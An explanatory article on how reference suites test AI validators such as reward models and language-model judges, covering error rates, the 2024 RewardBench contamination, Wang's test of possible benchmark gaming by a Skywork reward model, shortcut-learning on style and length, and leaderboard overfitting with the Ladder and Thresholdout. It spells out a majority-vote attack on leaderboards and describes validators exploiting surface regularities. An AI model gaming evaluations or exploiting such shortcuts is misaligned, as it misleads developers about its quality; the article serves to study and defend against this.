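# Reference suites for testing AI validators: how they are gamed, how they go stale, and how to renew them

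## What a validator is and how a reference suite tests it

An AI validator is a system that judges the output of other AI systems. It might decide whether a program works, whether an answer is correct, which of two replies is better, or whether a text is safe to show to a user. Developers use validators because human judgement is slow and expensive, and training a modern language model takes far more verdicts than people could supply. Validators make mistakes, so developers test them on a reference suite, which is a set of cases for which someone has already decided the correct verdict. Developers use the validator's score on the suite to estimate its quality. The reliability of that estimate depends on where the cases came from, who has seen them and how old they are.

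### From generator to suite

A generator produces outputs, a validator judges them, and a reference suite tests the validator. The suite's owner is the person or organisation that picks the cases, settles the verdicts and decides who may look at them.

All four parts appear in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI project that measured how well AI agents replicate machine-learning research. The agents were the generators. For each of 20 published papers, an agent had to read the paper, write the code from scratch and run the experiments. Grading a single attempt by hand could take an expert tens of hours, so the researchers had a language model do the grading. A rubric split the 20 papers into 8,316 small requirements, and the model marked each one as met or unmet. To check how reliable those marks were, the researchers graded attempts at five papers themselves and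 compared the results. These graded attempts form the reference suite, which they named JudgeEval. The validator they chose, built on OpenAI's o3-mini model, reached an accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.48 for random marking. A version built on the o1 model reached 0.84 but cost $830 per paper instead of $66.

Newer models have replaced both the o1 version (December 2024) and the o3-mini version (January 2025), but the dependence between the parts has not changed. The best agent in the main experiment scored 21.0%, a figure calculated from the validator's verdicts, including any wrong ones. The 0.83 in turn depends on the hand grades. Many projects have no equivalent of JudgeEval. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) observe in their survey, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, that researchers widely use language models to assess other systems but rarely scrutinise the assessments.

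Validators come in several kinds, and four of them recur throughout the literature.

- A **reward model** takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher for a better response. ArmoRM, an open model built on Meta's Llama 3, is an example. Developers use the number as a training signal: they adjust the generator so that its responses earn higher scores.
- A **language-model judge** is a general-purpose language model with instructions to grade. It receives the output and some criteria and writes a verdict, as o3-mini did in PaperBench.
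- A **safety classifier** sorts text into permitted and forbidden. Meta's Llama Guard, for instance, labels a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe and names the category of hazard.
- **Automatic code tests** run a program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A sorting program passes if every list comes back in order.

Code tests involve no learning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) makes the same distinction between rewards that a fixed rule computes and rewards that a trained model predicts. Both kinds can be wrong, and a reference suite can test both.

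### One item, step by step

Each case in a suite, called an item, holds a prompt, one or more outputs, and a reference verdict, the judgement that the suite treats as correct. The best-known format for reward models comes from *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a suite of nearly 3,000 items from the Allen Institute for AI. Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one.

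In one of these items the prompt contains a paragraph about the Amazon and a request to count how often the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in it. The chosen response gives 2, 2 and 1. The rejected response gives 1, 2 and 1. The reward model scores the prompt together with the chosen response, then, separately, the prompt together with the rejected one. If the first score is higher, the model passes the item. Its score on a group of items is the percentage passed, and a model that guessed at random would get 50%. (A successor, *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), mostly sets one right response against three wrong ones, which lowers the random score to 25%.)

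The word "Amazon" occurs seven times in that paragraph, so both responses are wrong, though the chosen one is less wrong. Lambert and colleagues discarded many pairs for this reason, but this one remained. "Chosen" therefore means only that a response is better than the alternative, and a validator can pass the item without being able to count.

The scores themselves have a precise meaning, which comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two responses, and $r$ for the reward model's score. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a person would prefer the first response to the second:

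$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the probability is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or about 73%. Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses that people have compared, adjusting it until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices those people made.

The result depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, so a reward of 1.5 does not by itself mean that a response is good. The suite keeps even less information than the formula, because it counts a lead of 0.01 (a probability of 50.25%) as a pass just like a lead of 4 (98%).

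### Two kinds of error

Many validators look at one output at a time and accept or reject it. They can go wrong by rejecting a correct output or by accepting an incorrect one, and a useful test counts these errors separately. Take an invented validator that has judged 1,000 outputs with known reference verdicts:

| | Validator accepts | Validator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | 720 | 80 | 800 |
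| Output is incorrect | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of correct outputs that the validator accepts, here 720 of 800, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects, here 140 of 200, or 70%. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 860 (720 + 140) of 1,000, or 86%.

Accuracy is the figure people usually quote and the easiest to misread. A validator that accepted everything would score 80% on this table while catching no errors. Accuracy also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect outputs. If the same validator checked 200 correct and 800 incorrect outputs from a weaker generator, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, it would accept 180 of the correct outputs and 240 of the incorrect ones. Its accuracy would fall to 74%, and more than half of the outputs it accepted would be wrong, compared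 with one in thirteen before.

The distortion carries over into whatever the validator measures. In Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the relation takes a simple form. If $\theta$ is the true share of correct outputs, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the share that the validator will accept on average is

$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

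With the rates from the table, a generator that is right 20% of the time appears to be right 42% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 84%. Weak generators look better than they are and strong ones look worse, so the gap between these two shrinks from 70 points to 42. Anyone who knows the two rates can solve the formula for $\theta$. The rates have to come from cases that people have graded, and those are quickly used up. Lee and colleagues calculate that, in one example with these same rates, it takes about 200 graded cases to get an interval for $\theta$ narrower than 0.1, even with unlimited machine verdicts.

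Research on code tests uses the same two measures under the names true positive rate and true negative rate, which *AetherCode* (2025) defines as the share of correct programs that pass and the share of incorrect programs that fail. The suites can be very large because programming contests leave behind millions of submissions already marked right or wrong. *CodeContests+* (2025) used 1.72 million of them, across 10,166 problems. It attributes a low true positive rate to mistakes in the tests and a low true negative rate to gaps in what the tests check.

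*CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that, by this measure, the tests in CodeContests, a widely used collection, rejected 81.52% of incorrect programs. Adding more tests raised the figure to 89.35% but caused more correct programs to fail. The new tests in *CodeContests-O*, refined over several rounds of feedback, rejected 90.89% of incorrect programs and passed 89.37% of correct ones, so they still misjudged about one in ten of each.

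A suite of paired responses can reveal the same asymmetry if its owner designs it to. Some safety items in RewardBench contain requests that a chatbot should refuse, while others contain harmless requests with alarming words in them, which it should answer. A reward model called UltraRM-13b passed 66.2% of the items that called for a refusal and 94.8% of those that called for an answer. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a chat model that Lambert and colleagues tested as a reward model, passed 80.5% and 41.6%. UltraRM-13b leans towards answering and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat towards refusing, and a single average would hide this from a developer choosing between them.

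### What a suite score is taken to claim

When a developer reports that a validator scored 90% on a suite, most readers expect about nine in ten of its verdicts to be right in use. That expectation depends on three premises.

1. **The items were new to the validator.** If the validator's training data contained the items or close variants of them, a high score may reflect memory.
2. **The items resemble what the validator will judge in use.** A generator that appears after the suite may make mistakes of a kind that no item contains.
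3. **The reference verdicts are right.** If the people who settled the verdicts made a mistake, a validator that repeats the mistake gains a point and one that avoids it loses a point.

Technical papers sometimes state these premises as assumptions. Lee and colleagues, for example, first assume that the human-graded cases and the cases in use come from the same source. They also treat human judgement as the truth, with any disagreement among the graders already resolved. They later relax the assumption of a common source, and their correction remains valid when the proportion of right and wrong outputs changes, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

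That proviso is hard to meet, because a validator may be good at catching one generator's errors and poor at catching another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that when an evaluator measures a judge's error rates once and applies them to every model in a comparison, the corrected result can favour the wrong model with high apparent confidence. This happened in real data as well as in simulations. *LLMs instead of Human Judges* (2024) collected more than 70,000 human-judged cases for testing language-model judges. It recommends checking a judge against human verdicts on the particular task before using it there, which gives a stronger guarantee than a general suite does.

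Reference verdicts are most reliable where a fact settles the matter, such as a bug in a program, and much less reliable where people prefer one reply to another. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on several older collections of human preferences peaks at 60 to 70% because the annotators disagreed among themselves. A validator that scored 95% on such a collection should therefore be treated with suspicion.

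### Why a score can rise

If a validator of computer code scores 82% on a suite and its next version scores 90%, at least three things could explain the increase.

An engineer may have obtained the items and added them to the training data so that the new version would top a leaderboard. This is called gaming, which means deliberately raising a score without making the improvement that the score is supposed to reflect.

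Or the team may have trained forty versions, run them all on the same suite and released the one that scored highest. This is overfitting even though nobody cheated, because some of that version's lead is luck with these particular items and will disappear on others.

Or the team may have noticed that the validator missed loops that stop one step too early, and written new training examples of that bug. If the validator now catches more such bugs in programs that aren't in any suite, it has really improved.

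The score is 90% in all three cases. Testing on fresh items of the same kind would expose the first two, because the gain would shrink or vanish. It could not distinguish the engineer who cheated from the team that got lucky, because those two cases differ in what people knew and intended.

The general principle behind these worries is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities. The law applies both when developers train generators to score well with a validator and when they build and select validators to do well on a suite. In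 the first case, training past a certain point can stop improving the outputs or make them worse (overoptimisation).

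## Leaked items and learned regularities

Training data can give a validator a head start on a suite in several ways, and they don't all affect the score alike.

In the simplest case, an item leaks together with its verdict. If a reward model's training data contained the RewardBench item about the Amazon paragraph, with both responses and the verdict, the model could pass the item from memory.

The training data might instead contain only the prompt, paired with other responses that somebody else ranked. Training on these may raise the model's score a little, but it may also lower it if whoever ranked them had different standards from the suite's owner.

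A validator can also learn a regularity of the suite without having seen any of its items. If the better answer is the longer one in 70% of the items, a model that always prefers the longer answer scores 70%, which is 20 points above chance. A stock phrase at the end of every prompt can have a similar effect, because a model trained on many texts with that phrase may judge the same content more accurately with the phrase than without it.

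The usual check is a search for copied text. It finds leaked prompts, reveals little about leaked verdicts and mostly misses regularities.

### The RewardBench overlap of 2024

In September 2024, Skywork AI released about 80,000 preference pairs (prompts with a better and a worse response) for training reward models. Skywork trained two reward models on them, and the larger one ranked first on RewardBench with 93.8%. Other developers began to train on the same data.

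In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled the pairs from seven public datasets. Almost three-quarters of the pairs came from four Magpie datasets. To generate the prompts for these, researchers gave a chat model the opening of a conversation with the user's message left blank, and the model filled it in. A chat model then wrote several responses to each prompt, the reward model ArmoRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the pair.

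Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's first author, found that many prompts made this way were not new, though they should have been. His note *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, posted under the username natolambert, lists 673 matches between RewardBench prompts and the Skywork data. Of these, 233 were in the mathematics subset, 297 in six programming subsets and 63 in two subsets of requests that a chatbot should refuse.

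Lambert thought it likely that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, which generated one of the Magpie datasets, on some of these prompts, and that the model then reproduced them when given a blank message. He also noted that some RewardBench prompts had come from popular training sets such as Alpaca. The overlap could have arisen in either way without anyone at Skywork cheating, and Lambert called it unintentional.

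The leaked share of RewardBench is probably smaller than the 22.5% implied by 673 matches among 2,985 items. Lambert's script searched six source datasets separately and added up the results, so a prompt with matches in two of them counted twice. The programming subsets also pose the same problems in six languages, and each subset has between 44 and 53 matches, which suggests that about fifty leaked problems produced all 297 programming matches.

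Lambert published the overlapping prompts and a cleaned copy of the dataset, and flagged leaderboard models known to have trained on the original. Skywork released its own cleaned version, v0.2, after removing the matching pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had written. This cut matching training prompts from 5,402 to 445. The number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell much less, from 673 to 460, because the deleted training prompts had matched only a limited set of items. Liu and colleagues considered the remaining matches likely benign.

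They also ran the search on two other widely used datasets. Preference 700K matched 800 RewardBench prompts, more than Skywork's data did, and Nectar matched 381. Several top-ranked models had been trained on such data, so the flag singled out only one of several datasets with the same problem.

When Skywork retrained its two models on the cleaned data, the smaller model's score rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and the larger's from 93.8% to 94.3%. Scores also rose, by 0.5 and 2.0 points, on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which holds the mathematics and programming items and therefore most of the matches. Liu and colleagues point out that removing real contamination should have lowered the scores. They suspect that the preferences in many of the deleted pairs conflicted with RewardBench's. That is plausible, because the verdicts in the Magpie pairs came from ArmoRM and not from the suite.

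The retraining is decent evidence but not a clean experiment, because retraining alone can shift a score by half a point and an average can hide a change on the matched items. Comparing each model's accuracy on matched and unmatched items would have been a more direct test. Still, many prompts seem to have leaked without inflating the score, and the word "contamination" on a leaderboard suggests something worse.

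### What a search for shared text can find

Lambert's method is an n-gram search, where an n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. It has four steps.

1. Take the prompt of every RewardBench item and the first user message of every training pair.
2. List every run of 7 to 13 consecutive words in each. (The software's default settings ignore capitals, punctuation and one-character words.)
3. For each RewardBench prompt and each training prompt, count the runs they share.
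4. Treat any count above zero as a match.

The count gives an idea of how much text two prompts have in common. A shared passage of $L$ words contains $L - n + 1$ runs of length $n$, so for a passage of at least 13 words without repetitions the total is

$$\sum_{n=7}^{13} (L - n + 1) = 7L - 63$$

The highest count among Lambert's examples is 2,128, which corresponds to an unbroken passage of 313 words. Two other examples, with counts of 350 and 294, correspond to 59 and 51 words, and all three are copies. A passage of exactly seven words has a count of 1 and is also a match, although it may be just a common phrase. The total of 673 therefore includes both verbatim copies and an unknown number of coincidences.

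The search's larger weakness is that it can miss leaks. It compares only prompts, so it can't show whether the responses or verdicts leaked too. Zhilin Wang (2025) points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that anyone can defeat the search by having a language model reword the prompts, and that it can miss multiple-choice questions with the options shuffled. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier research on the same weakness, including cases where a dataset derived from a benchmark carried the benchmark's content into training without any exact match.

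Searching the preference data cannot reveal what the validator's base model had already learned. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference pairs, and they seldom know everything that was in that model's earlier training data.

The best recent evidence on this comes from ordinary benchmarks, which test generators. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers. The paper counted a question as leaked only if the whole text matched. By this rule, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%.

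The experiment's result is closely relevant to validators, although it tested none. RewardBench's programming items derive from HumanEval. A developer who built a reward model on ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base would start with a model that could reproduce the correct solutions to most of those problems from memory, and a search of the preference data would find no leaked items.

The same researchers distinguish leaked test items from tuning aimed at a benchmark, in which developers write similar examples or train on its answer format without using the test itself. A validator tuned this way learns the benchmark's regularities.

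### Wang's test of Skywork-Reward-V2

In July 2025 Skywork released a second generation of reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the flagship, with only 8 billion parameters, beat every other open reward model on all seven suites used. It averaged 88.6%, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model. Skywork collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million after filtering. The flagship also trained on some of the rejected pairs, with the better and worse responses swapped.

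Wang found the results too good to be true. He was particularly surprised by those on JudgeBench, a suite of difficult response pairs in which one response is correct. A reward model scores a response in a single pass, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of words first. Yet Skywork reported that its flagship reward model scored 79.9% on the suite's knowledge questions, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 67.5% at its highest effort. o3-mini was well ahead on reasoning and coding questions.

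Skywork had published the training data for its first generation but not for its second, so Wang could not search for copied text and looked for a regularity instead. The prompts for JudgeBench's 154 knowledge items all include an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times at the end, as in "KKKKK". The instruction makes answers easier for a program to extract and has no bearing on which response is right. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses, which still stated the answer once. He then ran five Skywork models on both versions.

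| Reward model | Original items | Edited items | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, flagship | 80.5% (124) | 66.9% (103) | 13.6 points (21 items) |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% (115) | 70.1% (108) | 4.6 points (7 items) |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% (107) | 63.6% (98) | 5.9 points (9 items) |
| 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, cleaned data | 59.7% (92) | 53.9% (83) | 5.8 points (9 items) |
| 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, original data | 58.5% (about 90) | 53.0% (about 82) | 5.5 points (8 or 9 items) |

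*Wang's percentages, with the corresponding number of items out of 154. His figures for the last model do not convert to whole items.*

All five models scored lower after the edit, so it was not as neutral as Wang intended. Perhaps the repeated letters made the final answer easier to recognise. The flagship's extra loss of 12 to 14 items needs a separate explanation. It led its closest sibling by nine items before the edit and trailed it by five afterwards.

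The 14-item gap between the two models' losses, 21 and 7, is suggestive, but a slightly different set of questions could have narrowed it considerably. Wang gives only net losses, and a model may have lost some items while gaining others. If neither model gained any, and their changes were independent, the gap would be about 2.8 standard errors. If each gained five items, it would be about 2.1. The starting scores are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues report 76.6% for the sibling model on the unedited items, which is 118 items, while Wang counted 115. With Skywork's starting scores, the losses would be 20 and 10, a gap of 10 items instead of 14.

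Wang also chose the test after he had seen the results and begun to doubt them, which made it easier to mistake a chance difference for a finding than if he had fixed the test in advance. He describes the design as imperfect and concludes only that the flagship "possibly (but not definitively)" gamed the suite.

Wang is not neutral either. He is first author on HelpSteer2, an openly published preference dataset from NVIDIA, and he worked on the company's Nemotron reward models, which Skywork's models overtook on RewardBench. This doesn't make his numbers wrong, and others can repeat the edit because he describes it clearly and both JudgeBench and the models are public. A repeat by someone without a competing model, with gains and losses listed item by item, would be more useful than further argument about motives.

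### Skywork's account

Liu and colleagues state that they removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with the opening prompt of an item in any of the suites. The current version of their paper adds that they did this before each round of data selection. They used Lambert's script with a looser threshold than the seven words used in 2024, so shared passages of 7 to 12 words would have stayed in. The data for the first round was the cleaned 2024 collection, in which 460 RewardBench prompts still had matches under the seven-word rule.

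Neither side discusses what this account implies for Wang's result. The instruction to repeat the letter is longer than 13 words, so if Skywork's filter worked as described, it should have deleted every training pair whose opening prompt contained that instruction, whether or not the rest came from JudgeBench. Then either the filter failed somewhere, or the flagship got its sensitivity from text that the filter would miss, such as responses, later turns of a conversation or reworded instructions.

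The base model is another possible source of leakage. Wang noticed that the reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B did much better than those built on the newer Qwen3 8B, and he wondered whether Llama had already seen some of the material. He reports gaps of 13.4 points on RM-Bench, another of the seven suites, and 10 points on JudgeBench, and says the models were trained on the same data. But those figures compare Qwen3 with the flagship, which had extra data. With the same data, the gaps in Skywork's table are 10.2 and 6.6 points, still large for two models of the same size.

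Skywork does not appear to have replied publicly to the test. The paper approvingly cites an earlier post by Wang about reward-model evaluation, but not this one. The current version does address another of his complaints, that nobody had shown the models to be useful for training a generator. Liu and colleagues used the flagship's closest sibling to train a version of Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama model averaged 40.9 on four tests of chat ability, compared with 34.4 when they used their best reward model from 2024. On a private set of human preferences, the sibling agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

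These results make it hard to dismiss the second generation as a product of leakage. They don't rule out leakage for the flagship, the model that lost 21 items, because Skywork ran both checks only on its sibling models.

### Sentinels: testing the suite for shortcuts

Wang's edit tested particular models for a regularity he happened to notice, but researchers in machine translation can test the suite itself. Their validators, called metrics, are programs that score a translation, usually by comparing it with the original sentence, a human translation or both. At the annual WMT conference, organisers rank metrics by how well their scores agree with human ratings.

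Perrella and colleagues (2024) proposed adding "sentinel" metrics to the ranking. A sentinel is trained in the ordinary way but without information it needs to assess translations properly. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes three sentinels: one receives only the translation, one only the original sentence, and one only the human reference translation. The last two never receive the text they are scoring, so they can't assess its quality. If they still rank high, the ranking method is rewarding something other than the ability to assess translations.

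*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* compares four ways of ranking metrics. Under three of them, the sentinels given only the original or only the reference ranked 25th. Under the fourth, they ranked 13th and 15th, ahead of metrics that were given the translations.

The likely reason is that a metric given only the original can learn that long or complicated sentences tend to be translated badly, which improves its results under a method that compares translations of different sentences. It still can't distinguish a good translation of a sentence from a bad one, because it must give every translation of that sentence the same score.

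The sentinel that was given only the translation ranked between 6th and 16th. This result is harder to interpret because garbled grammar is a real fault that a reader can spot without the original. The sentinel's high rank shows that a validator can do well on the suite largely by judging fluency, but not that fluency is irrelevant to quality.

The idea is easy to apply to suites for reward models. An owner could train a model on responses without their prompts, write a program that picks the longer response, and run both on the suite. A score well above 50% would show how many points a validator could earn without judging whether the response answers the request. The test takes few resources and needs no access to anyone's training data. But it depends on the owner thinking of the right shortcut, and a sentinel for length would not have found the repeated letters in JudgeBench.

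RM-Bench similarly protects against one shortcut, favoring attractive style. In its easy items the better answer has the more elaborate presentation, in its normal items the styles match, and in its hard items the worse answer has the more elaborate presentation. A model that judged only by style would pass all the easy items, half the normal ones and none of the hard ones, averaging 50%.

Real models are closer to this pattern than one would expect from their RewardBench scores. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a reward model on Skywork's cleaned 2024 data. It passed 87.6% of the easy items, 70.6% of the normal ones and 42.4% of the hard ones, the last of which is worse than chance. Skywork's own larger model from 2024, which scored 94.3% on RewardBench, passed 42.1% of the hard items.

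Poor training data may be one source of this regularity. In early experiments that they left out of their main results, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on contradictory preferences tended to rely on surface features such as text format. If half the training pairs favour one kind of content and half favour the opposite, formatting may be the only consistent signal left. A model that learns this regularity will score higher on any suite that shares it, even if nobody has looked at the suite.

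### Who gains from hidden training data

The two Skywork cases differ in what outsiders could check. In 2024 the company published its data, Lambert searched it, and the models trained on it were flagged on the leaderboard. In 2025 the company kept its data private, so outsiders could not search it, and the suspicion rests on one indirect test.

Wang argues that leaderboards encourage this. Gaming is risky for a developer who publishes everything needed to reproduce a reward model, because others can check the data for leaked items. A developer who releases the model but not the data runs much less risk. If readers look only at the scores, developers who withhold their data can game their way past open developers who stay honest.

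Wang compares this to the used-car market in George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons". Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a bad one won't pay full price for a sound one, so owners of sound cars stop selling and the average quality drops. Wang fears that developers of open reward models might give up in the same way.

The leaderboard flag makes the problem worse in one respect. Developers are likely to be flagged only if others can inspect their data, so the easiest way to avoid a flag is to publish nothing. Wang would instead have every leaderboard label every model as open-source, open-weight (the model is public but the data isn't) or closed. That would remove the penalty for openness, though readers still couldn't tell from a label how much of a score to discount. For the longer term, he suggests suites with secret items, or a standard test in which each reward model trains the same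 generator, which he admits would be expensive. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected new prompts from people instead of reusing those of older benchmarks.

The argument about incentives is sound whether or not Skywork gamed anything, but Wang offers no evidence that honest developers are leaving. As he acknowledges, companies also have ordinary commercial reasons for keeping data private.

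He also leaves out a benefit of openness. Because the 2024 data was public, Skywork could delete the matching pairs, retrain its models and show that the scores held up, and anyone who doubted the result could repeat the exercise. The company has no comparably convincing way to answer critics of its 2025 flagship unless it releases the data.

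## Overfitting by repeated selection on the same held-out items

A suite can give misleading scores even if none of its items has leaked. When a team tries many versions of a validator, or many prompts for a language-model judge, on the same held-out items (items kept out of training) and keeps the highest scorer, the published score partly reflects that version's luck on those items. This is called adaptive overfitting.

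### The best of fifty

Suppose a team has 50 validators that are all equally good. Each would give the right verdict on 75% of the cases it might ever meet. The team tests them on 154 items, the number of knowledge items in JudgeBench. A typical validator gets 115 or 116 right, but chance spreads the scores around that figure with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{154}} \approx 0.035$$

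or 3.5 points. If the validators' errors are independent, the highest of 50 scores lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the middle, and 2.25 × 3.5 is 7.8 points. The team would report about 83% for a validator whose true accuracy is 75%, and its lead over the other 49 would be pure luck.

With 1,865 items, the size of RewardBench 2, the standard deviation falls to 1.0 point and the inflation to 2.3 points. The same calculation gives these values for other cases.

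| Equally good versions tested | 154 items | 1,865 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 7.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

*Average number of points by which the best version appears too good, with a true accuracy of 75% and independent errors.*

Inflation depends more on the number of items than on the number of versions. Going from 50 versions to 1,000 adds only 3.5 points of inflation on the smallest suite, while making a suite four times as large halves the inflation.

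Real validators' errors are correlated. Versions from one team usually share a base model and most of their training data, so they tend to fail on the same items. If a suite happens to contain many of those items, every version's score drops together. Picking the highest scorer inflates the result only through luck that differs between versions, so correlation reduces the inflation. If the correlation between any two validators' results is $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.8$, two of the 50 validators would be right or wrong together on 92.5% of items (compared with 62.5% if they were independent), and the inflation on 154 items would be 3.5 points instead of 7.8.

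*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that contemporary image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, made very similar errors, and that this similarity made a test set last longer, both in theory and in experiments.

The example also assumes that the 50 validators are equally good, which is the worst case. Suppose their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, as much as chance does. The best score would then be about 11 points above the average, and half of that lead would be real. Picking the highest scorer is still sensible, but publishing the score used to pick it is a mistake, because a single run on fresh items would give an unbiased one.

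### When later versions depend on earlier scores

So far all 50 validators existed before the test began, and for that situation statistics offers a simple guarantee. If $k$ validators are fixed in advance and tested on $n$ randomly drawn items, then

$$P(\text{at least one score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

For one validator and 154 items, the score is within 10.9 points of the truth with 95% probability. For 50 validators, all the scores are within 15.7 points with the same probability. Testing 50 times as many validators widens the margin by less than 5 points, because the margin depends on $k$ only through its logarithm.

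In practice, developers see that version 12 scored higher than version 11 and use what they learned to build version 13. Version 13 then carries some information about the suite's verdicts, even though nobody has revealed them. This violates the inequality's requirement that each validator be independent of the items.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed an attack on machine-learning competitions that shows how much difference this can make. On a suite that asks for accept-or-reject verdicts, the attack would work as follows.

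1. Submit many random lists of verdicts.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, take a majority vote among the lists kept.
4. Submit the result of the vote.

Each surviving list agrees with the reference verdicts slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 500 random lists and 154 items, the best single list would score about 62%. The vote would score roughly 84%, but it would do no better than chance on any other items. The inflation from the vote grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, while the inflation from picking the best of a fixed set grows only with $\sqrt{\log k / n}$.

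Few teams would do this on purpose, but a team that merges its highest-scoring versions into one model does a milder form of it.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish less, using an algorithm called the Ladder that controls what developers learn from the held-out items. The suite's owner chooses a step size, such as 2 points, and applies the same procedure to every submission.

1. Compute the submission's score on the hidden items.
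2. Compare it with the best score published so far.
3. If it is higher by more than the step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

If the best score so far is 76%, the developer sees "76%" for a version that scores 77.3% and also for one that scores 60%. The developer can't tell the two apart, and so can't use small fluctuations to choose between versions.

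The proof works by counting the possible histories of published scores. A score that starts at zero and rises by at least 2 points each time can rise no more than 50 times before it reaches 100%. Most submissions therefore leave the published score unchanged, which limits the number of possible histories. Since the developer's choices depend only on the history, it is enough to apply the inequality for fixed validators to every version that could arise under any possible history.

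With a suitable step, the gap between the published best and the true accuracy of the best submission is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The number of submissions hardly affects the error, even if the developer uses every published score to design the next version. Because the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of items, halving it takes about eight times as many items. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can reduce the error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, even when all the submissions are fixed in advance. The luck in the example of the 50 validators therefore remains, but the Ladder prevents developers from building on it.

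The theorem's guarantee is weak for suites as small as those used to test validators. With 1,865 items, 50 submissions and the best possible step, it guarantees with 95% probability only that the published score is within about 26 points of the true score. Narrowing that to 5 points would take more than 250,000 items. These are worst-case figures, and the algorithm does much better in practice. Under the voting attack, with 4,000 hidden verdicts, scores on an ordinary leaderboard were badly inflated, while the Ladder showed only a small bias.

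That experiment used a version of the Ladder with no step size to choose. A new submission must beat the old best by one standard error of the difference between them, computed item by item. If two validators disagree on a fifth of 154 items, the standard error is about 3.6 points, so the new one needs a net gain of six items. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. This shows that the Ladder does little harm, but the competition had shown little overfitting to begin with.

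Developers can still overfit to the hidden data under the Ladder when the sample is small, because each new best score it publishes lets them learn that their latest change helped on that data. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, exploited this in a simulation with 120 cases, split into three roughly equal parts, and 1,000 variables unrelated to the outcome. They added one variable at a time and kept each one that produced a jump in the published score. After ten rounds, the leaderboard error had fallen to about 0.4, although the true error was close to 1. They propose publishing an average over random resamples of the hidden cases, so that developers learn less from each score.

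The attack needs thousands of submissions, so a limit on submissions would stop it unless the developer opens more accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a different approach, an algorithm called Thresholdout. It uses a training set that the developer may inspect freely and a held-out set that stays hidden. It also has a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget. For each validator the developer wants to test, it does the following.

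1. Compute the validator's score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold plus a little random noise, return the training score.
3. If they differ by more, return the hidden score with random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
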